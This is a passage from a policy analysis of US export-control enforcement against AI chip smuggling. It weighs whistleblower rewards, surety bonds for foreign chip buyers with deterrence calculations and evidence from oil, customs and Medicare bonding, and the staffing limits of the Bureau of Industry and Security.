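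The worry that BIS would pursue fines to raise money is more serious for this programme than for the SEC's. The SEC's fund held $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, but the SEC can't use it for general enforcement. The fund pays only for awards and for certain work by the SEC's inspector general, which cost $7,833 that year. BIS could spend its own fund on enforcement unless Congress adopted the limits that IAPS recommends.

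BIS might also struggle with the volume of tips. The SEC received a record 53,753 complaints and referrals from all sources in fiscal year 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before (Orrick, 2026). BIS is far smaller and would have only 60 days to assess each report. If it received a tenth of the SEC's volume of whistleblower tips alone, or 2,700 a year, and each took two working days to check, it would need about 25 people working full time.

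IAPS replies that insiders would send better leads than BIS has now, often with documents, and that Congress increased the bureau's funding by 23% for fiscal year 2026. A tip with serial numbers and an address could save an investigator weeks. But agencies do overlook good tips. Call and colleagues cite the man who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud to the SEC five times over nine years without success. BIS would be wise to hire people to read the tips before it advertises rewards.

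### Which changes would help most?

Counting forfeited goods toward awards would probably help informants most when they expose resellers with little cash. A reseller may have only $2 million in the bank but 100 servers worth a total of $30 million in its warehouse. If agents seized the servers and the informant could claim 10% to 30% of their value, she would receive $3 million to $9 million. Unlike an award based only on a fine, this would also give her a reason to report early, because the government can't seize servers that have already reached Shenzhen.

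Congress would have to change the award formula, which counts only fines in both the House and Senate texts. The House bill as introduced also rewards a forfeiture only if some of the proceeds reach the awards fund, but it puts only fines into that fund. Seizures abroad would still be difficult, since a Malaysian court might not hand the servers over to the United States.

An assured payment would help too, though even the House version's compulsory awards would be worth nothing if BIS collected nothing. BIS could make smaller cases more attractive by copying a 2020 SEC rule. When the maximum award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes it will pay the full 30% unless the whistleblower did something wrong or gave little help. In the case of the reseller with $2 million, the supervisor could then expect $600,000 instead of wondering whether she would get $200,000.

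Congress could go further and let BIS pay a fixed sum for a tip that stopped a large shipment, whether or not anyone paid a fine. Neither chamber's text provides for this, but the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme already pays for information about terrorism without waiting for a fine. Twenty payments of $500,000 would cost $10 million a year, about a third of the median annual total of export penalties. BIS would need another source of money in years when it collected few fines.

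Informants abroad need safety as well as money, and the bill offers them little beyond confidentiality. The United States has a visa for foreigners who provide critical information about criminal organisations, but Congress caps these visas at 200 a year. Reserving some for export cases might persuade a data-centre engineer to report smuggling if she would otherwise have to keep living near the people she reported. The SEC can raise an award when part of the offence happened abroad, because such cases are harder to detect without an insider. BIS could do the same.

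Grunewald suggests that, alongside this programme, informants could be allowed to sue violators themselves, as they can under the False Claims Act. About 90% of the $2.2 billion that the government recovered under that law in 2022 came from such cases. Private lawyers could then pursue large sellers when BIS had no investigators to spare. They would have little reason to sue a penniless reseller in Kuala Lumpur, though, because they would be working for a share of the same $2 million. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida also ruled that these lawsuits were unconstitutional. If the ruling survives on appeal, Congress would find it much harder to extend them to export controls.

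## How would a surety bond on exported chips work, and how have such bonds done elsewhere?

A reseller with only $2 million in seizable assets can lose no more than $2 million, whether BIS or a private lawyer brings the case. With a surety bond, a richer company promises before the chips ship to pay if they are diverted. Drillers, importers and medical suppliers in the United States already post surety bonds. These bonds have had mixed results, mostly because they were too small or officials were slow to claim on them.

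### How a surety bond works

A bond involves three parties. The bonded party takes on an obligation, such as keeping servers out of China. An authority, here BIS, can make a claim if the bonded party breaks that obligation. The surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the claim up to a fixed limit, called the penal sum. The bonded party pays the surety a yearly premium.

Suppose BIS required the reseller with $2 million to post a $10 million bond before buying 100 servers for $30 million. If the servers went to China, BIS would claim $10 million from the surety. The surety would then demand that money from the reseller, because a bonded party agrees to repay whatever the surety pays out. The surety would recover only the reseller's $2 million and lose the other $8 million.

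The surety therefore has a reason to investigate the reseller before signing. If it put the chance of a claim at 1%, it would expect to lose $80,000, or 0.8% of the penal sum. At 10% it would expect to lose $800,000, or 8%. The premium has to cover that expected loss plus the cost of the paperwork.

Real premiums vary in much the same way. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) reports that oil and gas producers in Texas typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the penal sum a year. Producers with weak finances or poor safety records could pay more than 10% to 15%. Sureties might also ask them for collateral, which is assets the surety keeps if it has to pay a claim. If the chip reseller's owners had to put up $8 million of their own as collateral, they and the company would have $10 million at stake instead of $2 million.

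A bond differs from the alternatives mainly in who pays when the violator can't:

| | Cost to an honest company | Who bears the loss after a violation | If the violator has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A premium, and perhaps collateral | The violator, as far as the surety can recover it | The surety still pays the authority |
| Liability insurance | A premium | The insurer | The insurer pays, but usually not for deliberate crimes |
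| Cash deposit | The whole sum, tied up for years | The violator | The authority keeps the deposit |
| Fine | Nothing | The violator | The authority collects little or nothing |

A cash deposit is the simplest of these for the authority, but few companies choose it. In Texas, 97% of bonded producers bought a bond from a surety or bank instead of depositing their own assets.

How well a bond works depends on how much the surety can find out about the company. In Boomhower's model, a surety that can observe safety efforts charges careful companies less, which gives companies a reason to be careful. If the surety can't observe those efforts, the bond works like a tax, driving some weak companies out of the business without making the others more careful.

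This is a bigger problem with smuggling than with drilling, because a smuggler, unlike an oil company that has an accident, intends the violation from the start and tries to hide this from the surety. A sensible surety would probably ask a five-month-old reseller with unknown owners for collateral worth most of the penal sum, which would make the bond little different from a cash deposit. Still, the surety would have more reason to check carefully than an auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays, because it would lose its own money if it trusted the wrong company.

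### Has anyone proposed one for chips?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for surety bonds on AI chip exports, and none of the main chip bills before Congress would require them. Proposals to combat smuggling have focused on licences, tracking and informants.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a licensing system that is one of the closer ideas to a surety bond on chips. Sellers would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good compliance record might be exempt if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. Violators would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments, but these penalties would have little effect on a shell company that handles a single order. A bond could fill that gap, but its terms have to be worked out from other industries and the known smuggling cases.

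BIS could probably make a bond a condition of a licence, which exporters now need for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. ECRA forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. A bond premium doesn't seem to count as one, because it goes to a private surety, though an exporter might argue otherwise in court. Requiring bonds on sales to countries where exporters need no licence, such as Japan, would take a new rule or law.

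### Who would post the bond?

A bond is least useful for a company that can already pay its fines. Dell or Microsoft would pay premiums but be no easier to punish. The companies that can't pay are further down the supply chain. A foreign reseller is liable if it diverts chips, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracing the chips through its records may be impractical without its government's help.

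A reseller might own the servers for only a few weeks, while a data-centre owner keeps them for years and can show them to an inspector. The best arrangement is probably for the first foreign buyer to post a bond before the servers ship, and for the data-centre owner to replace it with its own bond once the servers are running.

BIS could forbid the server maker to ship until the maker had confirmed the bond with the surety. That would take one call, which is much easier than finding out who is behind a company in Bangkok. The surety should be one that the US Treasury has approved for federal bonds, so that BIS can collect in an American court instead of pursuing money in Malaysia or Hong Kong.

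### What would trigger payment?

Requiring a criminal conviction before BIS could claim on the bond would delay payment too long. Prosecutors say Super Micro's servers went to China in April and May 2025, and Liaw was still awaiting trial in December 2026. A Chinese buyer could have used the servers for most of their useful life before the surety paid anything.

Another possibility is to let BIS claim on the bond once it has shown that the chips reached China. It wouldn't have to prove what the bonded party knew, but it would still need evidence from abroad, such as a serial number from a server in Shenzhen.

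The strongest version would put the burden of proof on the owner. BIS would name some chips, and the owner would have, say, 30 days to show that they were working and in the right place. The surety would pay for any that the owner could not produce. Company-1 allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas, which would not have satisfied a demand for working chips.

This rule would be harsh on an honest owner whose data centre burned down, so the bond should allow exceptions for proven accidents and thefts. It should also set the sum owed for each missing chip, because a court would struggle to value the harm to national security. With 800 chips in the 100 servers, a $10 million bond comes to $12,500 per chip. If 200 were missing, the surety would owe $2.5 million. It could contest the number missing but not the amount due for each.

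### How long would it run, and what would end it?

A one-year bond would expire before many schemes were discovered. In the cases that *5G CATS* (2026) reviews, investigators reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. Prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. A one-year bond on the first of those exports would have expired 22 months before the charges.

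Chips also stay valuable for a long time, as the rising price of the six-year-old A100 shows. A bond might therefore have to run for five or six years, perhaps with a penal sum that shrinks as the chips age.

Sureties would rather not commit for so long. They commonly renew bonds each year and reserve the right to cancel with notice. If a surety could cancel when it became suspicious, BIS would lose the bond just when it needed it. The terms could require the owner to find a new surety or show BIS the chips before the notice ran out. If the owner did neither, the old surety would have to pay.

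When AI chips are resold, the seller's bond should likewise stay in force until the buyer has posted its own. This would make sellers wary of buyers who couldn't get a bond. Without such a rule, a bonded owner could avoid its obligations by selling to a shell company. Some sellers of American oil and gas wells may have done something similar, passing clean-up costs to companies that would never pay them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. They found that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value companies, and that the new owners were less likely to plug them.

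BIS would release a bond when the owner had accounted for all the chips or the chips no longer needed protection. Acceptable evidence could include an inspection or a signed reply that showed a chip's location. Inventory logs would also help, though a log alone is easy to forge. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already requires "Data Center Validated End Users", operators it has approved in advance, to keep such logs and report twice a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests verifying the disposal of chips, which BIS could do for those the owner says are broken or obsolete, so that nobody could quietly resell them.

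### Oil and gas: better conduct, but too little money

The best evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from Texas. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars, and a small company could avoid both the bill and any fines by going out of business. In 2001 and 2002 the state imposed $5.2 million in penalties for breaking oil and gas rules but collected only $1.7 million. When it failed to collect, the reason was usually that the company had closed and had no assets.

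Texas first required bonds in 1991, but it let companies with four years of good behaviour pay a $100 annual fee instead. Companies chose that option in 76% of licence renewals over the next decade. A clean record doesn't show that a company can pay for damage, so the rule exempted many of the companies that most needed a bond. BIS would do better to exempt chip buyers with large assets in the United States than those with clean records.

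In 2001 the state legislature extended the requirement to every company. A company with up to 10 wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond, which would cost $500 a year at a 2% premium or $3,750 at 15%. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had assigned the renewal months long before, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

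Many small companies closed when the rule took effect. Among companies producing since before 1997, 14.9% closed that year, up from 9.2% the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. The rate rose from 16.5% to 28.3% in the smallest fifth of companies and hardly changed in the largest fifth. In Boomhower's 2015 analysis, the companies that closed had broken water-protection rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Other operators acquired 88% of their leases, so most of the sites did not shut down.

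Pollution risks fell too:

- Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16.
- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%.
- Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well, fell by about 69%.

These three results are less certain than the one on closures, because they compare Texas before and after the change, and something else might have improved at the same time. The blowout rate dropped when the law passed in June 2001, months before anyone had to comply. Perhaps companies were trying to earn lower premiums, but the drop could also have had another cause. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller but still large, at 51%. His case is also stronger because only small drillers committed fewer violations. The record of large drillers, which could already pay for damage,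 hardly changed, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) illustrates.

Most of the improvement came from companies that stayed, not from bad companies leaving. In the 2015 analysis, violations fell by 19% overall and by 16% among the companies that stayed. So even a cheap bond can make companies more careful if they need one to get a licence and a surety is watching their record.

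It is doubtful that a chip bond would work as well. A driller that follows the rules saves on premiums and gives up only the few thousand dollars it costs to plug a well, while the hypothetical chip reseller would give up a $15 million gain. Texas sureties could also look up each company's history of violations, but a new shell company has no history. The Texas results are therefore better evidence that bonds would keep penniless resellers out of the market than that they would deter a smuggler who managed to get a bond.

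Boomhower measured how companies behaved, not how much Texas collected from sureties, and the bonds were too small to cover many large failures. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, plugging 1,000 wells of average depth would cost $6.6 million, but the largest blanket bond was $250,000, less than 4% of that. After a wave of bankruptcies during the pandemic, Virginia Palacios of Commission Shift, a Texas campaign group, said taxpayers would have to pay to plug the abandoned wells, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*.

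The federal government made the same mistake on its own land. It has required drilling bonds since the 1920s because bankruptcy law limits what small producers can be made to pay, according to The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy research group. But it left the minimum for a single lease at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024. *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025), by the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, lists the failure to adjust for inflation among the reasons the old bonds didn't protect the public. The minimum is now $150,000 for a lease, or $500,000 for all of a company's wells in a state, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). Before the minimum rose, Congress had already set aside $4.7 billion of public money to clean up abandoned wells, most of them on state and private land.

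Large companies can be underbonded as well. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined the biggest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020. The drillers had bonds worth $281 million to cover estimated clean-up costs of $1.6 billion. Public Citizen campaigns against fossil fuels, but the $1.6 billion is the companies' own estimate.

A chip bond fixed in dollars could become too small within months rather than decades, given how fast B300 prices rose in China during 2026. BIS would need to tie the penal sum to current chip prices and update it often.

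### Customs bonds: importers that vanish before the bill arrives

American importers post bonds to guarantee that they will pay their duties. These bonds have worked badly for anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. The importer pays a deposit when the goods arrive, but the government may not set the final rate until years later. If the rate goes up, the importer owes the difference. Some importers are small shell companies that have disappeared by then, as a chip reseller set up for one order might.

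The usual bond is 10% of a year's duties and fees, with a minimum of $50,000. A new importer that brings in $5 million worth of garlic and pays a 10% deposit, or $500,000, needs only the minimum bond. If the final duty rate is 100%, the importer owes another $4.5 million, and the surety will pay at most $50,000 of it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2016) that about $2.3 billion in duties, including those on subsidised imports, was still unpaid on goods imported between 2001 and 2014. The customs agency did not expect to collect most of it. The bonds evidently did not stop importers from disappearing. The agency sometimes struggled to collect even the small sums the bonds guaranteed, because sureties fought some claims in court, partly over how long the agency had waited to make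 them.

From 2005, Customs required shrimp importers to post larger bonds, which covered roughly a year's anti-dumping duties. The GAO concluded in *Customs' Revised Bonding Policy Reduces Risk of Uncollected Duties* (2006) that this made the government more likely to be paid, but it was concerned that Customs had applied the policy unevenly. The World Trade Organization ruled against the policy in 2008, and Customs dropped it in 2009. Malaysia or Thailand might bring a similar complaint against a chip bond that applied only to certain countries, though the United States would presumably cite national security.

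For chips, the penal sum should depend on the shipment BIS is reviewing rather than on the buyer's past trade. A formula based on last year's purchases would require the smallest bond from a company that had never bought chips, even though BIS lists that lack of history as a red flag.

### Medicare bonds: money that nobody claimed

Some suppliers of wheelchairs and other medical equipment sent Medicare false bills and then closed. Since October 2009, most such suppliers have had to post a $50,000 bond for each location. If a supplier doesn't return an overpayment, Medicare can claim on the bond.

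It is hard to tell whether the bonds improved suppliers' conduct, because Medicare began requiring accreditation, an outside check on suppliers' quality, at almost exactly the same time.

The health department's inspector general reported in *Surety Bonds Remain an Underutilized Tool to Protect Medicare From Supplier Overpayments* (2013) that Medicare had recovered less than $1 million through suppliers' bonds, although it could have claimed tens of millions. Officials had taken more than two years to settle how to make a claim, and suppliers paid premiums on the unused bonds throughout that time.

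BIS could easily repeat this, since it is short of staff and has no experience of collecting from sureties. Before accepting the first bond, it would need to decide who sends a claim, what evidence goes with it and how soon the surety must pay. A penal sum of $10 million would at least make each claim worth an official's time, which a $50,000 bond may not have done.

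## How large would a bond have to be to deter smuggling?

A $10 million bond would not deter the reseller with 100 servers and $2 million in assets. The reseller stands to gain $15 million from diverting the servers, while the most it could lose would rise from $2 million to $12 million with the bond. Diversion would still pay even if BIS were certain to claim on the bond.

With a bond of penal sum B, smuggling pays if

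**G > p × min(F, W + B)**

In this example, a bond deters the reseller if the chance of forfeiture is at least 15/(2 + B), where 15 is the reseller's gain, 2 is its reachable wealth and B is the bond, all in millions of dollars. A $13 million bond deters it only if forfeiture is certain. A $30 million bond, equal to the price of the servers, needs a 47% chance. A $58 million bond needs a 25% chance, because the reseller then has as much to lose as a company that could pay the full $60 million fine.

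The bond also has to grow with the gain. For the same reseller and the same $30 million order, these are the smallest bonds that would cancel the gain:

| Markup in China | Gain | Bond if forfeiture is certain | Bond at a 50% chance | Bond at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (late 2025) | $5.4 million | $3.4 million | $8.8 million | $19.6 million |
| 50% (the example) | $15 million | $13 million | $28 million | $58 million |
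| 100% (June 2026) | $30 million | $28 million | $58 million | $118 million |
| 400% (November 2026, high asking prices) | $120 million | $118 million | $238 million | $478 million |

In late 2025, a bond equal to the price of the servers would have been ample, because a 17% chance of forfeiting it would have cancelled the gain from smuggling. By June 2026, cancelling the gain would have required a 94% chance of forfeiture, and at November's highest prices the bond would not have deterred anyone.

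BIS would struggle to adjust bonds as quickly as the gain from smuggling changes. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) cites *Washington Post* figures for a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips. Vendors asked $3 million to $3.4 million in November, up from $2 million in September, while the US price was $500,000 to $600,000. At the midpoint of each range, the gain per server rose from $1.45 million to $2.65 million. A bond that matched the September gain would have covered only 55% of the November gain.

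### Who would lose the money?

These figures assume that the reseller, not the surety, ends up paying the whole penal sum. Without collateral, a $30 million bond would get BIS $30 million, but the reseller would still lose only $2 million, so apart from the premium it would have no more reason to obey the law.

The collateral has to come from outside the reseller's $2 million, for example from its owners or its Chinese customer. The amount affects the smuggler and the surety in opposite ways:

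| Collateral on a $30 million bond | Most the smuggler and its backers can lose | Chance of forfeiture that cancels a $15 million gain | Surety's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | Over 100% | $28 million |
| 25% | $9.5 million | Over 100% | $20.5 million |
| 50% | $17 million | 88% | $13 million |
| 75% | $24.5 million | 61% | $5.5 million |
| 100% | $32 million | 47% | Nothing |

A surety that holds cash collateral for the full value of a bond loses nothing if the bond is forfeited, so it has no financial reason to ask who the buyer is. Collateral of about 75% of the bond's value is probably the best compromise. BIS could enforce that limit by refusing bonds for which the surety holds more.

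### What would an honest buyer pay?

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) requires many offshore oil companies to guarantee the cost of removing their wells and platforms. BOEM's *Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis* lists what sureties charge, based on a 2018 study by the consultancy Scully Capital. The charges include the cost of the companies' collateral, usually a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay on demand).

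Applied to a $300,000 bond on a $300,000 server for five years, BOEM's rates give these costs:

| Buyer's credit rating | Collateral | Yearly cost per $1,000 of bond | Five-year cost per server | Share of server's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest investment grade | None | $5–$10 | $7,500–$15,000 | 2.5–5% |
| Investment grade | 10% | $12–$22 | $18,000–$33,000 | 6–11% |
| Speculative | 25–35% | $24–$36 | $37,000–$54,000 | 12–18% |
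| Highly speculative | 50–75% | $59–$83 | $88,000–$125,000 | 29–42% |

"Investment grade" means a rating agency thinks the company is unlikely to default. The small, unknown buyers for whom a bond would matter most are near the bottom of the table. An honest buyer of this kind might pay more for its bond than the 25% the US government charges on H200s going to China.

These costs would fall by 40% if the penal sum shrank by a fifth of its original value each year. A larger bond would raise them in proportion. At November's top prices, the bond would have to be $118 million to deter smuggling, even if forfeiture were certain, and the financially weakest honest buyers would pay more for the bond than for the servers.

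The oil rates are only a rough guide. Sureties have no history of losses on chip bonds, so they would probably charge more at first.

Premiums can be far higher than the expected losses they cover. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), a proposal to relax the offshore rules, examines companies rated just below investment grade, which would pay $13.7 million a year for bonds worth $327 million in total. BOEM estimates that dropping the bonds would add only about $1.6 million to the expected cost of defaults, and calls the premiums "an unjustifiable burden". That is a good argument against a bond meant only to reimburse the government, but a weaker one against a chip bond, which is meant mainly to prevent diversion.

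### Would sureties turn smugglers away?

The size of the penalty is only part of the case for bonds. Boyd (2001) points out in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* that companies that guarantee a polluter's debts can charge risky clients more and refuse the worst ones.

In the example with 75% collateral, the surety would lose $5.5 million if the servers went to China. Spending $50,000 to inspect the data centre and trace the reseller's owners would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a loss by about one percentage point.

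A surety would also be independent of the seller, so an insider like Liaw at Super Micro could not have approved a bond on the surety's behalf. A surety guaranteeing even a tenth of Company-1's purchases would presumably have wanted to see the servers running.

A smuggler can get past sureties' screening by applying to one after another until one issues a bond. If each surety spots a bad buyer 80% of the time, and their judgements are independent, a smuggler that tries five of them has a 67% chance of getting a bond. BIS should therefore require sureties to report refusals, and let other sureties see them. A refusal would give the next surety a reason to check the buyer more carefully, though it would not prove wrongdoing.

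### Where could a bond fail?

Labour economists have studied a similar device, in which a worker deposits money with an employer and loses it for shirking. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) applies that research to pollution and discusses three limits: moral hazard, a shortage of cash and legal restrictions. All three would affect chip bonds, and foreign governments and some very rich buyers would add to the difficulty.

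#### Proof and false claims

Proving a diversion can take months or years, as it did in the cases *5G CATS* describes. If BIS had only a 25% chance of proving one before the bond expired, the bond in the example would have to be $58 million.

Putting the burden of proof on the owner could raise the chance of forfeiture considerably. Boyd notes that some guarantees, such as letters of credit, give regulators almost instant access to the money, so the polluter has to show that it owes nothing. For chip bonds, that chance would then depend mainly on how often BIS demanded to see the chips and how hard its test was to fake. The random returns and signed location replies that Avellar and Grunewald examine would both be suitable tests.

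But a rule that makes it easy to claim against smugglers also makes it easy to claim against honest owners. An employer that holds a worker's deposit can profit by falsely accusing the worker of shirking, which is an example of moral hazard. BIS would have a similar incentive if it could spend forfeited bonds. Congress could send the money to the Treasury instead. It could also require the surety to pay into a court account immediately, so that an owner could contest the claim without delaying payment.

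The law may also limit the size of the bond. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that sets damages far above any plausible loss, though they tend to be more lenient when a statute requires the bond. If the bond only guaranteed a fine based on the purchase price, the reseller in the example could never owe more than $60 million. A $118 million bond would therefore need a forfeiture amount separate from the fine, preferably set by Congress in a statute.

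#### Honest buyers without cash

An honest new data-centre company might be unable to raise the $22.5 million in collateral for a $30 million bond. BOEM assumes that a bank will charge 1.75% of the collateral a year, or about $394,000, for a letter of credit, but a bank would probably want a cash deposit from a company with no track record. If the company's investors expected a 10% return, tying up $22.5 million would cost them $2.25 million a year, less any interest the deposit earned.

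Oil companies make the same complaint. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Supports BOEM’s Proposed Revisions to Offshore Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026) supports relaxing the offshore rules, which it says would reduce the burden on small businesses by about 90%. The office represents small businesses within the US government, so its support is unsurprising, but small chip buyers would have the same reason to object to a bond.

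Smith (2022), in *Can environmental bonds manage policy-induced risks?*, agrees that a large, long-term bond can exclude companies without the resources to post it. Smith proposes futures markets, where trades related to the risk could act as implicit loans to the bonded companies. This seems unlikely to help a small firm in Kuala Lumpur, because somebody would have to create an active market in the risk of chip diversion, and the smugglers would know more about that risk than anyone else trading in it.

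Paying for the bond in instalments would not work either. BOEM's current rules let existing offshore leaseholders provide a third of the money up front and the rest over three years, but a chip reseller could divert the servers before the second instalment was due.

Delivering the servers in instalments is more promising. Shogren and colleagues consider rising wages as an alternative to a worker's deposit, because a worker who expects higher pay later has more to lose by being fired. Similarly, BIS could license 20 of the 100 servers, check that they were running, and then license the next 20. A reseller that diverted the first batch would gain $3 million instead of $15 million and get no more servers. A patient smuggler could wait until it had all 100 before diverting them, though it would have to house and power them in the meantime. The bond would therefore need to grow with each batch.

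The server maker or distributor could also guarantee its customer. BOEM's proposal relies on a similar idea. It would remove $6.2 billion of the $7 billion in required guarantees, mainly by taking account of earlier leaseholders that are still liable for the clean-up. BOEM argues that these companies serve the same purpose as a surety.

Boyd prefers bonds to making business partners liable, because the partners may be insolvent too, they may spend years arguing over who owes what, and liability can distort whom companies deal with. Insolvency is a minor worry with Dell or a large distributor. But a server maker liable for its customers might stop selling to small ones, so it would make sense to let buyers choose between a guarantee and a bond.

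#### Sureties and political risk

An insurer can normally expect that most of its clients won't get into trouble at once. But if Malaysia barred American inspectors, every bonded owner there might fail to present its chips for inspection in the same month. With 50 bonds of $30 million each, sureties would face claims of $1.5 billion.

Sureties would probably want to exclude losses caused by a government. A blanket exclusion would be risky, because a smuggler with friends in government could have inspectors turned away. BIS could accept the exclusion only if the chips still responded to location checks, which do not need an inspector on site.

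There may also be too few sureties willing to sell the bonds. FindLaw's *Mining and the Vanishing Surety Bond Market* describes this problem in mining, where federal rules required even the smallest projects to guarantee the estimated cost of restoring the land. Oil & Gas 360's *Surety Industry Weighs In on New OCS Supplemental Bonding Requirements* reports that the sureties' trade association objected to the suggestion that the industry couldn't supply the larger offshore bonds BOEM demanded in 2016. The association has an interest in selling bonds, and BOEM withdrew the demand in 2020, so the episode is weak evidence either way. If no surety would cover chip buyers in Malaysia, a compulsory bond would amount to a ban on selling to them.

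#### Buyers who would pay the forfeit

Some buyers may treat a forfeited bond as part of the price. Boyd cites a study of Pennsylvania coal mines in which companies had forfeited bonds on more than 22,000 acres. Two-thirds of the land that required a bond remained unrestored. Some of the companies were presumably bankrupt, but forfeiting also saves a company money whenever the bond is smaller than the cost of restoring the land.

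A Chinese buyer could make the same calculation. If it bought a $550,000 server through a front company and was certain to lose a $550,000 bond, it would spend $1.1 million in total, about a third of the November price in Shenzhen. A state-backed buyer that needed the chips for military work might pay more than the market price.

A Chinese buyer could repay an intermediary for the lost bond without dealing with the surety. Many Chinese technology companies already avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

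Losing access to more chips would deter such buyers more than losing the money. A forfeiture should stop all further deliveries to the front company and to any other company that shares its owners, address or source of collateral. The buyer could set up another front, but it would have to find new collateral and persuade another surety.

#### Chips that outlast their bonds

A five-year bond on an A100 server from 2020 would have expired in 2025, just before the server's price in China tripled (Tom's Hardware, *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*). An owner that had obeyed the rules could then have sold the server with no bond left to forfeit.

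A shrinking penal sum makes this worse, because it relies on old chips losing value steadily. BIS could instead reduce the bond only when the chip's price in China fell, but honest buyers could not then predict what they would pay. A chip diverted after five years does much less damage than one diverted early, because China has gone without it for that time and better chips are available by then. A five-year bond seems a reasonable compromise, given the cost of longer ones.

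### When would a bond add to fines?

A bond adds to the deterrent effect of fines mainly when the buyer has few assets. It also has an advantage over higher fines, which give companies a reason to keep their assets out of reach. Boyd cites research by Ringleb and Wiggins, who estimated that companies' efforts to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by 20% between 1967 and 1980. Splitting a business into shell companies does not help a smuggler avoid a bond, because the collateral is due before each shipment.

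The markup also has to be fairly low, and BIS has to check the chips soon after delivery. Suppose the markup is 50%, as in the example, and frequent checks make the chance of forfeiture 80%. The reseller and its backers would need $18.75 million at stake, which is $16.75 million on top of the reseller's own $2 million. A bond of about $22 million with 75% collateral would achieve that. At BOEM's highest rate, the bond would cost an honest buyer 31% of the servers' price over five years, or 19% if the penal sum shrank evenly. That is expensive but perhaps tolerable for a company that cannot otherwise get a licence, especially if it could avoid the cost by finding a guarantor.

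This might work for Hopper chips if licensed sales kept their markup in China low. For Blackwell servers at November's prices, a bond large enough to deter a determined smuggler would be too expensive for most small honest buyers. A smaller bond could still keep out resellers that had no collateral and couldn't answer a surety's questions convincingly. For other buyers, BIS would have to rely on refusing licences or releasing the servers a few at a time.

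## What limits all three tools?

Releasing servers to a buyer a few at a time works only if somebody checks the first batch before the second ships. Somebody also has to read informants' tips, follow up on failed location checks and prove claims against sureties. Most of this work would fall to BIS, which is already short of staff.

### How many people does BIS have?

The Senate Appropriations Committee puts BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $235 million, up 23% from $191 million the year before. About half goes to the enforcement unit. In July, Kessler told a House committee that the unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad, and that its resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

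The export enforcement unit's whole budget is $122 million, which would buy roughly 200 eight-chip B300 servers at US prices. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the chips smuggled in 2025 were worth around $10 billion, so the budget is about 1% of that. The unit also has to police exports of guns, machine tools and aircraft parts.

BIS has requested $301 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2027, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* lists 290 more agents among the new posts. Even if Congress agrees, BIS will need time to recruit and train them.

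In fiscal year 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These inspections of foreign buyers covered all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips. Officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. If the 25 officials now abroad had made all of that 88%, each would have made about 65 in the year. At that pace, 40 more officials would add about 2,600 checks a year.

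Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited the buyer before shipment for roughly one application in 560. That weakens the licence requirement BIS introduced in November for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. A licensing officer in Washington can ask for a buyer's accounts or its contract with a data centre, but a smuggler can forge both.

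A few very large buyers account for most of the known smuggling, so BIS could cover much of the trade with a couple of hundred visits a year to the biggest buyers in Southeast Asia, provided that the inspectors switched the machines on.

Each new tool would add to the workload, although other people could do some of it:

| Tool | New work for BIS | Who could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks on buyers | Reading sellers' files | Accredited auditors |
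| Location checks | Following up chips that do not reply | Owners, if they had to explain each failure |
| Whistleblower rewards | Sorting tips and opening cases | Informants' lawyers, who have a reason to drop weak claims |
| Surety bonds | Setting sums and proving claims | Sureties, which would screen buyers |

The rewards programme might need about 25 people just to read tips, equal to 8% of the enforcement unit's current positions. Location checks could create even more work. If BIS tracked a million chips and one in a thousand failed to reply each month for an innocent reason, it would get 12,000 false alarms a year, more than six times the number of end-use checks it makes now.

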